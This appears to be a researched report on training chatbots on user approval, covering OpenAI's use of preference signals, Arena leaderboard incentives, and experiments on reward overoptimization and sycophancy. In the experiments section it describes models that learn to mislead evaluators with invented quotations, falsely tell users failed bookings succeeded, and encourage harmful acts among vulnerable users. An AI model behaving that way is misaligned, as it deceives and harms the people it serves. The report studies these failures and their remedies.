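In a memo on 1 December, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), adds that OpenAI was to pause side projects such as its video generator Sora for eight weeks. A week after the memo, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap described the push on stage as an effort to speed up improvement in particular areas of the models (Fortune, 2025).

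The memo also asked for better use of user signals. The Journal explains these signals in passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes in a post of the same title. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same request and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", and people involved in training said it was a large part of why GPT-4o did so well with users.

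LUPO resembles a private version of Arena on a far larger scale. Arena's text leaderboard has collected a little over 5 million votes since 2023, and OpenAI could show its users that many comparisons within days. LUPO's feedback also came from the people whose subscriptions OpenAI wanted to keep, whereas Arena's visitors may never use ChatGPT.

According to the Journal's sources, prerelease versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. If this is right, OpenAI saw a model become more popular without becoming much more capable. However, the quoted passages include no scores, and part of what users liked may have been a real improvement that the tests didn't measure, like writing better condolence letters.

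GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This fits the other evidence that GPT-4o was already flattering people before OpenAI added the thumbs signal in April 2025. It also makes the December memo more surprising, because Altman was asking for better use of the kind of data that had contributed to that episode. OpenAI could make better use of this data without using more of it, for example by filtering out choices that reward flattery or giving user signals less weight on medical and emotional questions.

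Users' reactions still influenced OpenAI's later releases, but it is unclear how the company used them. In its release notes for GPT-5.3 Instant (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model "directly reflects user feedback" about tone, relevance and conversational flow, and described these as problems that benchmarks don't always reveal. OpenAI may have trained the model on millions of choices between answers, or staff may have read complaints and rewritten the rules for the model's tone. Training on users' choices carries a greater risk of flattery, because it would reward whatever users chose.

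Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscribers leaving the service remained a problem. Such a target would help explain why OpenAI was looking at popularity again within months of publicly apologising for flattery.

### Should a company overrule its users?

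A serious argument for OpenAI's attention to usage is that people know more about their own lives than a company's staff do, and their choices are evidence of what they value. GPT-5's better performance did not prevent the backlash in August, and a company that looked only at test results would have kept believing it had improved everyone's chatbot. In LMArena's (2026) funding announcement, Peter Deng of Felicis, a venture capital firm that invests in Arena, says progress "can't be measured in labs by benchmarks alone". He has money at stake, but the argument doesn't depend on his endorsement.

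Overriding people's choices for their own good can also be paternalistic. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI appeals to "the principle of treating adults like adults", and it now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Someone who lives alone and enjoys a chatty assistant may reasonably resent an engineer who decides that a more reserved one would be healthier.

OpenAI's staff had this argument in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when they debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating AI friends, use the company's language model. Some said that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Others, including the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, thought the arrangement was too risky for vulnerable people. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and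 that some of the harm had been foreseen.

The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company removes an option that people have knowingly chosen, such as a friendly tone selected from a menu. OpenAI would not be removing such an option if it stopped using return rates to choose its default models, because users who come back have not asked for anything by doing so and may not know what brought them back.

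OpenAI would still have to choose a default, and relying on experts has its own problems. Staff may prefer a dry, cautious style that suits people like themselves. Asking users some weeks later whether the advice had helped would give better evidence than either their first reaction or the staff's taste. A delayed survey would not catch everything, but users would have had time to find out, for example, that a café selling soggy cereal attracted no customers.

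### Arena ranks as launch claims

A company gets usage figures only after people start using its product, but it can have an Arena rank on launch day, when it most wants publicity. Meta advertised Arena rankings in its announcement of Maverick, and Google did the same when it announced an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025.

Hind (2025), in *Gaming the Arena*, treats this publicity as central to how such leaderboards work. In a descriptive study of LMArena, he argues that a "viral" desire for attention, inside and outside the AI community, drives the spread of public model battles and helps companies scale and sell their products. He calls developers' attempts to capture that attention "arena gaming". This would explain why a company might care about first place even when its lead is too small for users to notice. But Hind interprets how the platform works, and doesn't measure how often a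 rank changes a developer's plans.

There is less evidence that Arena scores decide which version of a model a company releases. Private testing would let developers choose a version by its score, and Singh and colleagues showed that Meta tested many variants this way. *Elo Driven Development*, a blog post by faizank that defends blind voting, calls Arena the laboratories' "pre-launch focus group". LMArena said in its funding announcement that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models. None of these sources names a release that a developer chose because of its private score. By contrast, four OpenAI employees described how HH, the winning candidate, had stood out for its return rate.

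The top-scoring version of a model does not always ship, as Maverick shows. Meta based its launch claims on the experimental version's score, but evidently did not use that score to decide which version people could download. Meta may have thought the released model was better for developers, or too far along to replace, but it has not explained the choice.

The same blog post argues that Arena is hard to game in practice because its users are so numerous and varied. That is a good point about memorised answers, but it doesn't apply to features that nearly all voters like, such as length. With more voters, a developer can measure the appeal of those features more precisely.

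### Arena's paying customers

Arena has a financial relationship with the companies it ranks. It launched its first paid product in September 2025 and now sells evaluations to AI developers and to businesses that use AI. Its announcement names OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies it works with. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* also lists Microsoft as a customer.

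Arena's annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025 and had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Annualised revenue scales recent revenue up to a full year, so $100 million is about $8.3 million a month. Customers pay by usage, so the total could fall quickly if a few large ones ordered fewer tests.

Investors have put $450 million into Arena. The company raised $100 million in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*, then $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October. The October round valued it at about 31 times its annualised revenue, based on the figures in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Investors paying that much presumably expect sales to keep growing, and the largest AI developers are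 obvious customers.

Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a piece of investor research, compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences, and describes the business as selling users' preferences back to AI labs. This creates a conflict of interest even if Arena never changes a score for money. A developer that pays for more detailed evidence of what users like can build a model they like more, which then rises in the rankings through honest votes. Arena also has a reason to avoid rules its best customers would dislike, such as a limit on private testing.

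Arena's answer is what its founders call structural neutrality. According to *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a 2026 summary of a podcast interview with them, this means that users' votes alone determine the scores and the code that processes the votes is public. On this account, Arena could not sell a higher rank without inventing votes or departing from its published method. The investors Arena named in its January announcement were venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm, not the leading AI developers. The company also has a strong commercial reason to protect its reputation, because a rank that seemed to be for sale would be useless in an advertisement.

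This is a good answer to the suspicion of bribery, but Arena's staff still decide how often each model appears, when to retire it, whether style control applies by default and how many private variants a developer may test. Each of these choices can affect the ranking even if every vote is genuine. Outsiders can run the public code, but only on the votes that Arena releases. The summary also says that real-world voting makes it "nearly impossible" for models to overfit, which is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick or with Cohere's training experiment.

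No public evidence shows that a payment has changed a model's rank. Arena could make the question much easier to investigate by publishing which developers buy its evaluations, when they started, and what data they receive. Researchers could then check whether customers' models rise on Arena after a purchase, and whether they improve as much on tests that Arena doesn't sell.

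## Experiments that train models on approval

The companies that collect the most votes and clicks publish little about how these data change their models. Researchers can get round this by training a small model on approval themselves and measuring its quality separately. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that such an experiment can record: whether an answer is correct, whether a person approves of it, and what score a reward model gives it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.)

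Developers mostly train on the reward model's score, because asking a person about every answer would be slow and expensive. Training can go wrong if the reward model gives high scores to answers that people dislike, or if people approve of answers that are wrong.

### A score that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, contains the best-known measurements of the first problem. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It picked one answer from each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used most of these choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and scored the results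 with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. For both methods, the researchers measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the chatbot's original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

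KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The original chatbot's score is set at zero. α governs the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling would give these results:

| Answers to choose from | KL | Gold score |
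|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

The proxy's score rises with each row of the table. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress, even though the answer it scored highest among 24 million would be no better than the chatbot's first. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the result for 60,000 well.

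Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold scores. In the earlier example of ten candidates, quality and surface appeal were independent and normally distributed, so a higher score always meant higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. So either the errors in their experiment had a different distribution, or the chatbot had found answers for which the proxy was badly wrong.

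Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger chatbot started with a higher gold score but gained less from optimisation, and its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

Later work has found the same pattern in training methods that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and finds that it fits well, although a simpler curve fits about equally well. Nobody seems to have a formula for how much extra human feedback would delay the fall in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes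 that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but did not find an explicit law for it.

The main weakness of the OpenAI experiment is that its "true" score also comes from a model trained to predict approval. The experiment shows predicted approval diverging from simulated approval, and it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct. A company could detect this kind of failure with an A/B test, which would show users' approval falling. In the A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, however, users seemed to like the new version.

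### More approval for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied the second problem by having people judge a model's answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

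For the reading task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, against two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of arguments about similar passages. For programming, they used a small DeepSeek model and rewarded it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because their evaluators usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

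The researchers then paid 35 freelancers to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs using 250 questions for each task. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
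|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To make the last two columns comparable, the researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

The evaluators seem to have stayed careful. They used the full three minutes for reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). But the trained reading model argued more convincingly for wrong answers, using invented quotations and statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that often passed all the evaluators' tests but failed others.

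The evaluators had only three minutes, but an average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, much like someone who asks a chatbot about a contract because they don't want to read it.

As a check, the researchers also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The extra persuasiveness therefore seems to come from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

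### A replication in which accuracy rose

The reading result is less secure than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model, and it gave the reward model no part of them. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

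The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to get a higher score. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Training on a reward model built from human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would have given 50%. In a further run they kept the newer model and the reasoning, but again gave the model only the start of each story and the reward model none of it. The model then did little better than guessing, though training didn't lower its accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from access to the text.

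This is the clearest example here of approval training improving an independent measure of quality. The chatbot could find the answer, so answering correctly was a good way to earn the reward. However, the experiment covered only one task with a small model, and it used preferences collected in advance rather than clicks from a product's users.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often can't check a long text either. That is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model saw, since it stood in for a hurried reader, but a weaker defence of cutting the chatbot's own copy, because someone who uploads a contract expects the chatbot to read all of it.

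The replication doesn't overturn the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two models. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but these affected only about a third of the problems, so the programming result may be more reliable. They don't dispute that training on users' reactions can teach a model to mislead people, which an experiment Carroll helped to run had already shown.

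### Harm aimed at 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the clicks and ran the next round with the updated version.

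In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when told about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs. When these users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

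Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so the researchers also tried a mixed population in which as few as 2% of the therapy users approved of harmful answers. The chatbot learned to give harmful answers to those users and suitable ones to nearly everyone else.

A short calculation shows why the small share offers so little protection. Suppose that a harmful answer raises approval by g among a share p of users and lowers it by l among the rest. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, the harmful answer raises average approval only when

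p × g > (1 − p) × l

With p at 2%, the gain per vulnerable user would have to be 49 times the loss per ordinary user. But if the conversation shows which kind of user is present, the chatbot can give each group the answer it rewards. The share p then no longer matters, as long as training includes enough vulnerable users for the chatbot to learn the pattern.

Average results would hardly reveal this behaviour. If approval rose from 50% to 90% among the 2% of users who were vulnerable and stayed the same for everyone else, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for a modest improvement. Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores were no different from the original model's.

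Some versions of the chatbot wrote out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, so a reviewer who skimmed it might have found it reassuring.

The simulation made it fairly easy to target vulnerable users. Each vulnerable user's background implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report that the effect didn't depend on this wording. All the therapy users were also considering something harmful, whereas most ChatGPT conversations don't involve anything like that. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it would do so in a real product. The training also increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

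### Persuading customers, voters and readers

A company may also train a model to win over people other than its user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had models write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that most of the audience preferred.

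The experiments trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with two methods. The table gives the results for the method that also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Misleading texts before training | Misleading texts after training |
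|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, which cover both training methods and include further checks for populist language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. In the other two, both for Llama's social media posts, disinformation fell.

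The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look sharper than this. It reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is correct for Qwen but amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these numbers come from different training methods.

The sales results suggest that deception wasn't the main reason for the models' success. Llama's win rate rose by nearly six points, while the share of its pitches that were misleading rose by about a third of a point. That increase is far too small to account for the gain, so most of it must have come from something else, such as better writing. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales. Training the same models on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the harm comes from pursuing approval and how much from fine-tuning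 itself.

Even so, small rates can matter at scale. If a shop used Llama to write a million pitches, the increase would add about 3,000 that misdescribed the product. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

### Advice after a quarrel

Users' approval matters most to a chatbot company, and some of the strongest evidence about users comes from an experiment that involved no training. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how people rate flattering advice and how it affects them. Their results indicate what a model would learn if a company trained it on such ratings.

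The researchers first compared advice from 11 models with advice from humans. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided against the writer in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

In the main experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version that affirmed their actions and half to one that didn't. Afterwards they rated the conversation and their intentions on seven-point scales.

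| Measure | Flattering version compared with the other |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |

Willingness to repair fell more in experiments with invented conflicts, by 21% and 28%. The October 2025 preprint included only one of these two experiments. The second, with 801 new participants, found the same pattern, and people's judgements did not differ significantly depending on whether they thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

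The ratings translate very roughly into a leaderboard lead. The flattering version's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher, and the published margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random user of the flattering version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other version about 59% of the time. On Arena's scale, a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 63 points, the gap between first and tenth place in the sample ranking. But few prompts are about personal conflicts. If they made up 5% of the total and the two models were otherwise equal, the lead would shrink to about three points.

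One experiment varied separately whether an answer sounded friendly and whether it took the user's side. Taking the user's side affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but friendliness made no significant difference to either. A leaderboard that fully corrected for friendly language could therefore still reward a chatbot for telling people what they wanted to hear.

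The evidence that the flattered users were worse off is less certain. In the invented conflicts, the online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so encouraging an apology was probably good advice. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment also had no neutral version, because readers often took attempts at neutral answers as agreement. The difference between the groups may reflect one chatbot's criticism as well as the other's flattery. The participants were all in the United States, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they later did.

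### Tested remedies

One possible safeguard is to keep the trained model close to the original. Developers often do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two models. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce a better gold score for the same KL divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Stopping early helps only if the developer knows roughly where the gold score peaks, and finding that point requires a measure of quality other than the reward.

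A developer can also correct for a known bias such as length, as Arena does with style control. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction during training changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the original model, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on the standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

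Filtering the data worked better. Before each round, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations in which it judged that the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever the user had clicked. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions tested was clearly the best. In the flight-booking example, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter was less likely to recognise this as harmful, and a user would be less likely to notice it.

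For sycophancy, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a penalty for agreement:

new reward = old reward − λ × agreement

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a separate detector measures how much the answer agrees with the user. In the earlier soggy cereal café example, the flattering answer scored 2.10 and the accurate one 2.00 when the thumbs signal had twice the weight of the primary signal. If the detector gives the flattering answer an agreement score of 1 and the accurate one 0, any λ above 0.10 puts the accurate answer ahead.

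The penalty can also overcorrect. If a user has a good business plan, the honest answer agrees with them too. If that answer scores only 0.05 more than one that invents objections, the same penalty would teach the model to invent objections. The proposal limits this risk by using the smallest correction that stops training from making the model more sycophantic. It doesn't aim to remove sycophancy the model already had.

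The evidence for this approach is encouraging but narrow. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. Training a chatbot on the corrected reward is a harder test, because the chatbot may learn to flatter people in ways the signal doesn't capture.

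Asking for feedback later would catch the false bookings, because travellers would have arrived at the airport without a ticket, but it would probably miss the trips the chatbot had talked people out of. Delayed feedback could even reward a model for influencing what users will think later. Williams and colleagues tested rewards over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But their training was unstable at that length, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

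### From simulated users to real ones

None of these experiments trained a model on clicks from a real product's users and then measured how those users fared, though some came much closer than others.

| Experiment | Source of approval in training | Real people who judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Choices by a larger reward model | None |
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models based on human judgements, or two simple program tests | 45 paid evaluators |
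| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs clicks | None |
| El and Zou | Choices by 20 simulated people | People who compared sales pitches in 925 cases |
| Cheng and colleagues | No training | 2,405 participants |

El and Zou provide the only direct comparison between a simulated audience and a real one. They asked people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated audience chose it 55.9% of the time. The simulation was evidently a good guide to which pitches people like, but the comparison covered only one model and one task, and it didn't test whether people noticed the misleading claims. It also offers little support for simulations of people in distress, whose reactions are probably harder to imitate than shoppers'.

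The ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected are the most likely to carry over to a deployed chatbot, because they come from people discussing their own lives with a model about as sycophantic as commercial ones. They also fit the report that ChatGPT users came back more often to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. It is less clear how people would respond after months of use, since some might tire of the flattery and others might come to rely on it.

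The general pattern of rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured probably applies to companies' models too, but the specific numbers don't. Gao's team kept each proxy fixed while optimising against it, whereas a company can collect new user reactions and retrain its reward model when the model's scores begin to diverge from them. Retraining would correct a reward model that misjudges what users like, but it wouldn't help when users like something that is bad for them.

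The results of the reading experiment depend largely on whether the model can answer correctly. A chatbot with access to the relevant document can often get approval by being correct, as it did in the replication. On questions where neither the chatbot nor the user can easily find the truth, such as whether a new business will succeed, a confident, well-argued guess may get as much approval as a sound judgement.

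A model could target vulnerable users only if the product gave it clues about who they are. Arena's visitors usually arrive without any history, so a model there has little information beyond the prompt, while a chatbot with a memory has much more. Williams and colleagues tested for targeting by giving their model nearly identical conversations in which only the user's character differed. A company could run the same test with the kinds of profile its own chatbot stores, to see whether a lonely or dependent user gets different advice about the same problem.
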